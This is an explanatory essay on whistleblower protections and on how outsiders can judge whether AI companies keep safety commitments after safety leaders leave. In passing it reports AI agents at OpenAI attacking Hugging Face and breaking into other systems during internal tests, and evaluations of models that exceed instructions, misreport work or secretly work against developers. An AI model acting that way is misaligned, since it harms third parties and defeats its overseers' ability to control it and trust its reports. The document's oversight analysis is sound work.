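OpenAI used vested shares to keep former employees quiet until one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign its exit agreement. Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), described the terms to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in Vox that May. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company and could not reveal that they had made the promise. The documents governing their shares let OpenAI cancel the holdings of anyone who didn't sign. Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

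Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, as chief executives often do. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

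Altman defended OpenAI by saying it had never used the clause, but the company had no need to cancel anyone's shares if the threat was enough to make people sign. The silence of former staff was poor evidence that they were content, because they had risked losing their shares if they didn't agree to stay silent.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested shares. He said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic wrote a similar promise into its scaling policy that October.

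### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked developers to accept four principles:

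- The company does not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay or shares.
- Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company does not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

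OpenAI answered that it agreed on the importance of debate and already had an anonymous hotline. An honest company would lose little by accepting the first three principles. The fourth is harder to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong. The signatories said that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could reduce the risk of a wrong decision further by agreeing in advance on what counts as failure, such as no written answer from the board within 30 days.

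### What a company should put in place

A company should settle its exit terms when it hires someone, because someone about to leave has little power to negotiate. The clause could read: "You may criticise our safety practices in public and tell any regulator anything. You may not publish model weights, unfixed security flaws or instructions for causing harm. Your vested shares, and your right to sell them, do not depend on signing anything when you leave." Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

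The agreement should also let the company reply. OpenAI said little about why it dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers in October 2026, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A former employee who makes a public accusation should have to let the company disclose the relevant records. Otherwise outsiders may hear only one side, and an employer can use her privacy to hide that it has no answer.

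The director who speaks privately to a departing safety lead during the handover should also write down any concern she wants answered, let her correct the note and send her the company's reply. An invented record might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern, 3 March | The monitor for biology questions misses most requests written in Korean. |
| Answer, 17 March | Engineers repeated the test and agree. We will delay the next release until they fix it. |
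| Leaver's reply, 20 March | I accept this, but nobody has checked Vietnamese. |
| Closed, 9 April | The monitor now passes in both languages. The committee's adviser repeated the tests. |

The company could publish how many concerns it received each year, how many it answered and how many are still disputed by the people who raised them. Receiving no concerns would look less reassuring than receiving twelve and resolving ten.

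People who stay also need a way to report concerns, but anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only three people have seen a test result, an executive who reads an anonymous report about it can guess the author. An outside law firm or ombudsman could receive the reports, remove identifying details and pass them straight to a board member. Some complaints will be mistaken or spiteful, and investigating them takes time away from safety work. That is tolerable if the company can close a weak complaint quickly, with a written reason.

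### What the law protects

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, has required parts of this since January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk broadly means one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

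The employee may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the law who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her from doing so. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

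Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses.

The second ground makes a published safety framework more valuable to staff. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so an employee who reports this is protected even if nobody was in danger. If an executive breaks a promise he made only at a staff meeting, an employee who reports it has to show a catastrophic risk to be protected. A company that commits to less in its framework therefore reduces what its staff can safely report.

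SB 53's whistleblower protections refer to employees, so it is unclear how far they cover people who have already left. They do not cover contractors, and they do not protect speaking to journalists or posting online. A researcher who trains models and has no safety duties would probably fall outside them, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government.

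European law covers more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, extends to contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former workers. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if an authority fails to take appropriate action within the legal time limit, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law, and a European court would struggle to protect an engineer in San Francisco from an American employer.

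The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or violations of federal law, and stop employers from making them sign those rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

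### What four leavers said

Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson each made a public statement when they left, and readers often inferred more from those statements than the four men had said.

| Who left | Reason he gave | What outsiders might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products, and his team struggled for computing power | OpenAI never meant to keep its 20% pledge |
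| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | He wanted work closer to his values | He knew the company was about to weaken its safety policy |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Competition makes it impossible for any company to build such powerful AI responsibly | Anthropic had begun to cut corners |
| Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | OpenAI's culture and pace leave too little room for care | He had seen a particular safety rule broken |

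Leike gave outsiders the most to check. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism of the company's safety culture, and Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power is easier to test than his complaint about culture, because a shortage leaves records and witnesses. Kahn's sources later supported the claim of a shortage, but they can't establish what OpenAI intended when it made the pledge.

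Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, revealed much less. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had studied why chatbots flatter their users and built defences against bioterrorism. On 9 February he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a whole series of crises, of which AI was one. He did not specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted, but he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that he planned to study poetry.

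About two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back dangerous models whatever its competitors did. The company must already have been drafting the change when he left, but he didn't mention it, and he may have been tired of the job without objecting to the policy. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in the same week as Sharma, was far more specific, and anyone can check in a few years whether she was right. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and feared OpenAI would abandon its promises to label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers.

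Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention and is the easiest to misread. He was a pretraining researcher, working on the first and largest stage of building a model, and had no formal safety role. Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the competitive pressure on both companies, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to get ahead, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

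That last remark is mild evidence that Anthropic was keeping its commitments, although Coxon had worked there for only four months and may not have been in a position to see a breach. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere about the danger but doesn't show that he knew more about Anthropic's safety reviews. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies.

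Neither company replied immediately to questions, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

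Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, so he knew better than most what the company told the public. In September 2026, while still an employee, he posted that the company was making big changes but that he wasn't sure they were coming quickly enough, Mint reported. Business Insider first reported his departure on 2 October, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, when his reasons were still unclear. He later explained them in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, and repeated that criticism to NPR a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

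Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson blaming an "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and he wanted new science to show that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training. It added, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

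OpenAI's answer doesn't fully address Robinson's objection. He was criticising a habit of moving fast and repairing the damage, and OpenAI adopted several of its pauses after its models had broken into other people's systems. The company's better evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved only days before it answered him, because it found that fault before release. Robinson's quoted criticisms don't identify a particular rule that OpenAI broke, so they are an informed judgement about the company's habits, not proof that it abandoned a commitment.

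### How much a resignation should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety commitments have weakened. Then its safety lead resigns and criticises it. The outsider judges that such a resignation is three times as likely if the commitments have weakened as if they have not, while a silent exit is only 1.2 times as likely.

It helps to imagine 1,000 such companies. Commitments have weakened at 300 of them and held at 700. The numbers below are invented to fit those assumptions:

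| What the safety lead does this year | Commitments weakened | Commitments held | Chance that commitments have weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns and criticises the company | 90 | 70 | 90 of 160, or 56% |
| Leaves without criticism | 72 | 140 | 72 of 212, or 34% |
| Stays | 138 | 490 | 138 of 628, or 22% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 9 to 7, or 56%, and multiplying them by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, or about 34%.

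A critical resignation should therefore worry the outsider a good deal, but it still leaves a 44% chance that the company has kept its word. A silent exit should barely change the outsider's estimate. The ratio of three is a guess, and a better one would depend on what the person said. Leike's complaint about computing power might justify a higher ratio, because his team would have been much less likely to make it if OpenAI had honoured the pledge. Coxon's ratio is close to one, because he would probably have resigned whether or not Anthropic had weakened its commitments. He thought no company could do this work responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. Robinson's ratio is somewhere between theirs, and Sharma's letter, despite its alarming tone, is closer to a silent exit.

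Legal threats make a silent exit weaker evidence that a company has kept its commitments. If strict exit terms had kept half of the critics in the table quiet, the silent group would have grown to 117 companies with weakened commitments and 175 without. The chance that a company had weakened its commitments, given a silent exit, would then have risen from 34% to 40%. A company that has kept its commitments therefore has a selfish reason to let former staff speak, because otherwise outsiders should be more suspicious whenever someone leaves quietly. The dismissal of Korbak and his colleagues could also make silence less reassuring at OpenAI if it makes other staff more cautious.

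Job offers have the opposite effect. Suppose competitors hire away another tenth of the safety leads in each group, all of whom would otherwise have stayed. The chance after a silent exit falls to about 33%, because more of those exits have nothing to do with safety. Departures due to illness, childcare or a wish to write poetry lower it too. An offer can also influence what a critic says. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of criticising OpenAI, and a person moving to a competitor has some reason to make the old employer look bad. In judging his criticism, other witnesses' accounts matter more than his motives.

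The last row of the table may be the least reliable, because it treats staying as a sign that things are well. A safety lead may stay until her shares vest, or because she thinks her replacement would be worse. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Hubinger's post suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic can voice such fears publicly and keep their jobs. But he was describing a danger that the company's leaders often mention. It would be riskier for a serving employee to write that a particular executive had ignored a particular test.

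## Judging from outside whether commitments still hold

Reporters cover the departures of AI companies' safety leaders closely, but outsiders can count each departure as separate evidence only if the leaders left for separate reasons. In the example above, a silent exit was 1.2 times as likely at a company whose commitments had weakened as at one whose commitments had held. Six silent exits for separate reasons would multiply the odds of weakening by about 3 and raise an outsider's estimate from 30% to 56%, as much as one critical resignation would. If a planned share listing or generous offers from competitors led all six people to leave, an outsider learns little more from six exits than from one.

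### Counting departures

When Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI became public in July 2026, aidatumpoint called him the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on how you count. The lists in Gizmodo and Tom's Guide together contain six names, not counting Ilya Sutskever, whose main job was chief scientist.

| Leader | Job at OpenAI | Left | In charge of safety reviews before releases? |
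|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment research team | May 2024 | No |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness, a policy team | October 2024 | No |
| Andrea Vallone | Led safety research on mental health | About a year after Brundage | No |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Summer 2026 | Yes |
| Joshua Achiam | Led Mission Alignment, then became chief futurist | July 2026 | No |
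| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Summer 2026 | No |

Of the people in Gizmodo's timeline, only Heidecke was the company's safety lead. The timeline leaves out his predecessor, Lilian Weng, who left in November 2024, but includes Leike, who had left 26 months before the news about Heidecke came out. Gizmodo admits that it defines safety leadership loosely. A stricter list for the same two years would include only Weng and Heidecke.

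A count of leavers also misses people who give up a safety post but stay at the company, as Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela both did when they stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team. Outsiders would do better to count how often each post changes hands. From July 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI changed its head of safety systems twice, and the Preparedness team lost its leader at least twice. That many handovers in two closely related jobs is more worrying than the list of six.

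Nobody can say whether six departures are unusual without knowing how many people could have left. Suppose OpenAI had eight senior safety leaders at any time and each stayed for four years on average. About four would leave every two years, and if they decided independently, six or more would leave about one time in five by chance alone. If OpenAI had twenty such leaders, about ten would leave every two years, so six would be fewer than expected.

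OpenAI doesn't publish how many senior safety staff it has or how often its other employees leave, and its main competitors don't appear to either. Journalists also watch OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals, so comparing the number of departures reported at each company would partly measure press attention. Other OpenAI executives were also leaving in July 2026, as the company prepared to go public.

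The most useful figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 remained of about 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The departures he described took place during 2024, so the group had lost nearly half its members in about eight months, which would be alarming at almost any employer. But Kokotajlo had resigned because he distrusted the company, and the figure depends on his own judgment of who belonged to the group. Most of those who left never appeared on a list of lost leaders. Fortune (2024) named two of the earlier leavers, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information.

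### Where the work went

When a company closes a team, it may reassign the work or drop it. Outsiders can try to find out which by looking for the name of a new owner and for later work of the same kind.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company and wider society on how to prepare for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led it, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years, and complained about growing limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). He said the team's economists would move to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others would join various teams. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team.

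The economists' work was clearly reassigned. OpenAI named a new boss for them, and in 2025 the company's economic researchers published a large study of how people use ChatGPT.

The other projects are much harder to follow. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, 16 months later. Villpress reported that Achiam became chief futurist, that the other members moved to different departments, and that OpenAI did not present this as a retreat from safety. Achiam left the company in July. Any project that Brundage had passed to him therefore lost its team twice, and then lost the executive who had taken it on. Someone at OpenAI may still be doing the work, but outsiders don't know who.

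Outsiders can't be sure what Mission Alignment did. Villpress describes its task as making powerful AI systems follow human values, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. But some of its projects came from a policy team, so it probably wasn't a purely technical group. When a company closes a team, it could prevent this confusion by publishing a short list of the team's tasks and who now owns each one.

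Chloé Bakalar's post looks more like a case of abandonment. Tom's Guide reported that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and left less than a year after joining. She had no team to carry on her work, and no successor is publicly known. However, policy and safety staff also deal with ethical questions, and she may not have had much to hand over after such a short time. Her title, "head of ethics", may have done more to reassure outsiders than to influence decisions.

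### A checklist for the first 180 days

An outsider can check nine things after a safety lead's departure becomes public. Setting dates for these checks in advance helps, because a company gives its best account of the handover in the first week, and journalists have usually stopped covering the story by the time the safety team starts to shrink.

| Day and item | Where to look | What would count as weakening | How a company could satisfy it in appearance only |
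|---|---|---|---|
| 30: successor | Company statements and press reports | The post is empty, or an interim holder has no end date | It names an executive who already has a full-time job |
| 30: rank | The announcement and the staff page | The new holder answers to a more junior executive | It gives her a grander title and a weaker reporting line |
| 30: decision rights | The safety framework and the terms of appointment | She advises where her predecessor approved | She can delay a release, but only if her manager agrees |
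| 90: staffing | Job advertisements, professional profiles and lists of report authors | The team shrinks or loses its only expert in a subject | It relabels other researchers as safety staff |
| 90: safety framework | The list of changes and archived copies of the web page | "Will" becomes "may", or a required test disappears | It adds pages on new risks while removing duties |
| 90: promised reports | The company's earlier promises, with their dates | A deadline passes without an explanation | It publishes on time but omits the disputed result |
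| 180: testing time | System cards and testers' own reports | Outside testers get four days instead of three weeks | They get three weeks with an early version that differs from the final one |
| 180: outside testers' access | The terms that testers publish | The company drops a tester or gains a veto over findings | It announces many partners, each of whom sees very little |
| 180: a costly decision | Release dates and the company's reasons for changing them | It overrides every warning and launches on time | It "pauses" a model it wasn't ready to sell anyway |

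Most of these checks need a baseline, so an outsider should save copies of the framework, the staff page and the latest system card on the first day. For OpenAI's outside testing, part of the baseline is already public. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. According to OpenAI, outside groups also tested GPT-5 before its launch for its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. If a later system card covered only two of those subjects, the outsider should ask why.

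Some signs that a company is keeping its safety commitments deserve more weight than others. Whether it has named a successor is weak evidence, because naming one is easy and a slow search may just mean that the company is being careful. Decision rights and testing time matter more, because a company can release a model sooner by weakening the first or cutting the second. The strongest evidence is a decision that put safety ahead of profit, but the absence of one proves little, since a company may go 180 days without facing a real conflict between the two.

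### OpenAI from July to December 2026

Heidecke's departure became public on 10 July 2026, so the 30-day check fell on 9 August and the 90-day check on 8 October. The answers to the final three items are provisional because the last check falls on 6 January 2027.

| Item | What outsiders can see | What they can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | Saachi Jain took over at once as interim head, and by late September the press had stopped calling her interim | Whether OpenAI has made her permanent |
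| Rank | She works under a vice president of research and safety | Whether Heidecke's post ranked higher before |
| Decision rights | OpenAI said that three heads of risk research reported to her | Whether she can delay a release herself |
| Staffing | Several senior people left or lost their jobs | How many people and chips the safety teams have |
| Safety framework | OpenAI announced a rewrite in August and described its process more loosely in November | What the new framework will require |
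| Promised reports | There is no clear sign of the first annual report on the company's mission | Whether state officials have had a private account |
| Testing time | OpenAI released new models in November | How much time testers had with the final versions |
| Outside testers' access | Four organisations agreed to work inside the company | What OpenAI will refuse to show them |
| A costly decision | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Who made the decision and what it cost |

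OpenAI did reasonably well at 30 days because it named a successor immediately, though it did not publish what authority she had. It did worse at 90 days, when the framework was overdue for an update, several experienced people had left, and outsiders could not tell how large the remaining team was. The departures alone don't show that the team shrank, since a growing company can replace the people who leave.

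The shelved model is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, though shelving it hurt the company less than it first seemed to. On 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The newer Astra was on the market within eight weeks of OpenAI shelving the last one, so the company gave up some weeks of sales and publicity but not a whole product generation.

Even a delay of a few weeks can be the right result of a safety process if OpenAI fixed the fault. Outsiders could check by comparing both models' results on the same tests for exceeding instructions and misreporting work. If the newer model did much better, the delay improved safety to some extent. If OpenAI changed the tests as well as the model, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had fixed the fault or only changed the version number.

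Together, the results suggest that OpenAI could still stop a launch after Heidecke left, but that its written promises became vaguer. It could improve its results in several rows of the table in a day by publishing Jain's powers and the size of her staff.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may well dispute this, but if Bonta is even roughly right, an outsider relying only on public sources would have missed most of the warnings.

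### The AI Safety Index

People who don't have time for a checklist can look up a company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public documents and surveyed the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit and giving written reasons. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

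Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability, which has four indicators, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed.

OpenAI narrowly missed the C+ overall grade it had received in the previous edition. It scored 2.28, and a C+ corresponds to 2.3, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising three of the 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have closed the gap. This difference is too small to show that OpenAI's safety work got worse.

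The written comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group and assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests the same month the institute published this advice. The reviewers also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

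The index doesn't cover what happened after Heidecke left, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the news. The next edition could cover that period, and it might come out close to OpenAI's 180-day mark, since the institute published its last two winter editions in November 2024 and December 2025.

The institute funds the index with its own money, and no company can block its access to public documents. But companies can decline to answer the survey, and the reviewers have no right to inspect private material. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

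Some of the index's reviewers are also campaigners. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the nonprofit Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's critical assessment of OpenAI. An outsider should not treat the index and that assessment as two fully independent opinions, though this connection doesn't make the grades wrong.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the companies fully kept these promises, outsiders would have the closest thing yet to an independent observer who remains inside the company after a safety lead leaves.

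On 22 September, OpenAI published four subjects it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify if the assessor finds that OpenAI broke one of its own rules, since delaying publication can't undo a past breach.

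On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people work inside OpenAI for four months, and talk freely only to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed, and a second study of OpenAI's monitors is still under discussion |
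| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | The pilot lasts six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI is giving these organisations more access than outside testers usually get. According to ITPro, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each study needs. They also have much more time than the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), those researchers had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they trusted less than their own. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them, compared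 with 18 for the three researchers.

But the assessors do not have the same access as employees, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. An employee can read colleagues' messages and ask anyone a question. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

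The rule on conversations is the most worrying restriction. If an OpenAI employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An engineer who has seen her manager ignore a test result is unlikely to report it on those terms. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in correcting errors, since an employee might misremember or misunderstand something, but it could review the claim after the conversation instead of controlling who may talk to Apollo.

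The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work there, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can ask them to remove confidential information from the report. They may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, which include the kind that caused the trouble in July. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides the equipment.

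Two of the terms partly make up for this. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI at least has a reason not to refuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, to explain the limits of Apollo's work, as an essential part of the deal. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints there directly. Those directors otherwise hear mainly from executives, so this direct line to the committee may be the most valuable part of the arrangement.

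OpenAI can end this access by declining to renew the pilots when they expire. Transluce's six weeks end in January, and although both sides intend a longer study in early 2027, they have not settled the details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can do such assessments rigorously and securely. METR and Apollo were already testing o3 for OpenAI in 2025. A small organisation that depends on a handful of developers for access to what it studies has some reason to stay on good terms with each of them, even if it never takes a fee.

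Goodfire is in a different position from the other three. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Zvi cites, but Goodfire declined. Its work will probably make OpenAI's models safer, but Zvi thinks it looks like contract work, and that seems fair. OpenAI's protocols do provide for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods.

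Zvi pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the biggest gap for anyone asking whether the company still keeps its commitments. The assessors will study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them, so all four could publish favourable reports even if OpenAI skipped a step that its framework requires. Transluce's planned second study comes closest to filling the gap, because it would look at how test results influence release decisions. OpenAI could fill it completely by letting an assessor choose three past releases and compare the records of each with the framework in force at the time.

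### Auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. OpenAI has since said that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord.

Assessors, however, investigate open questions, such as whether a model hides its intentions, while auditors check whether a company did what it had promised. Outsiders need that second kind of check after a safety lead leaves. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it is unclear what the auditors will be able to see, who will pay them and whether a company could dismiss one who reported a broken promise.

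Illinois will legally require large developers to undergo audits from 2028. A company that dislikes its auditor's questions will then be able to replace the auditor, but it will still need one. However, a developer that releases a major model every six weeks from December 2026 would release about ten before the requirement takes effect.

If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in finance, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. American law now requires the board's audit committee, not the executives, to hire a listed company's auditor. If the company changes auditors, it must report the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor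 must then state in writing whether it agrees with the company's report of the change.

AI developers could adopt that last rule now for their outside assessors. If OpenAI stopped working with METR, for example, it would have to announce this within days and explain any dispute, and METR could publish its own account alongside the company's. Outsiders would then learn of the change promptly, instead of noticing six months later that METR's name was missing from a system card.

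### The US government's testing centre

A government laboratory could avoid many of these problems because it doesn't need a developer's money. The United States has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its leadership has changed faster than OpenAI's.

In April 2026 the centre hired a director and dismissed that person within days, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Chris Fall then took the job and resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The government confirmed his departure on 20 July, ten days after Heidecke's became public. The head of the centre's parent institute became acting director, and nobody had taken the job permanently when Head Topics reported that autumn.

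The centre would do badly on the checklist. After 30 days it had no permanent successor to its director and had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that Congress began asking about this in August. Former officials said that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. That makes the director's decision rights unclear, and critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

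Taxpayers provide the centre's budget of $10 million a year, which would cover the base pay of about 18 people at the rate OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness. The centre depends on developers for access, because the government only asks them to submit new models for voluntary review. A company can end that access by declining to send its next model, and the White House can keep the review results from the public.

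Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget and kept publishing through the autumn, including a September study of GPT-6 Astra's simulated cyberattacks. Anyone checking on an American developer may learn more from the British government than from the American one, as long as the companies keep giving the institute their models.
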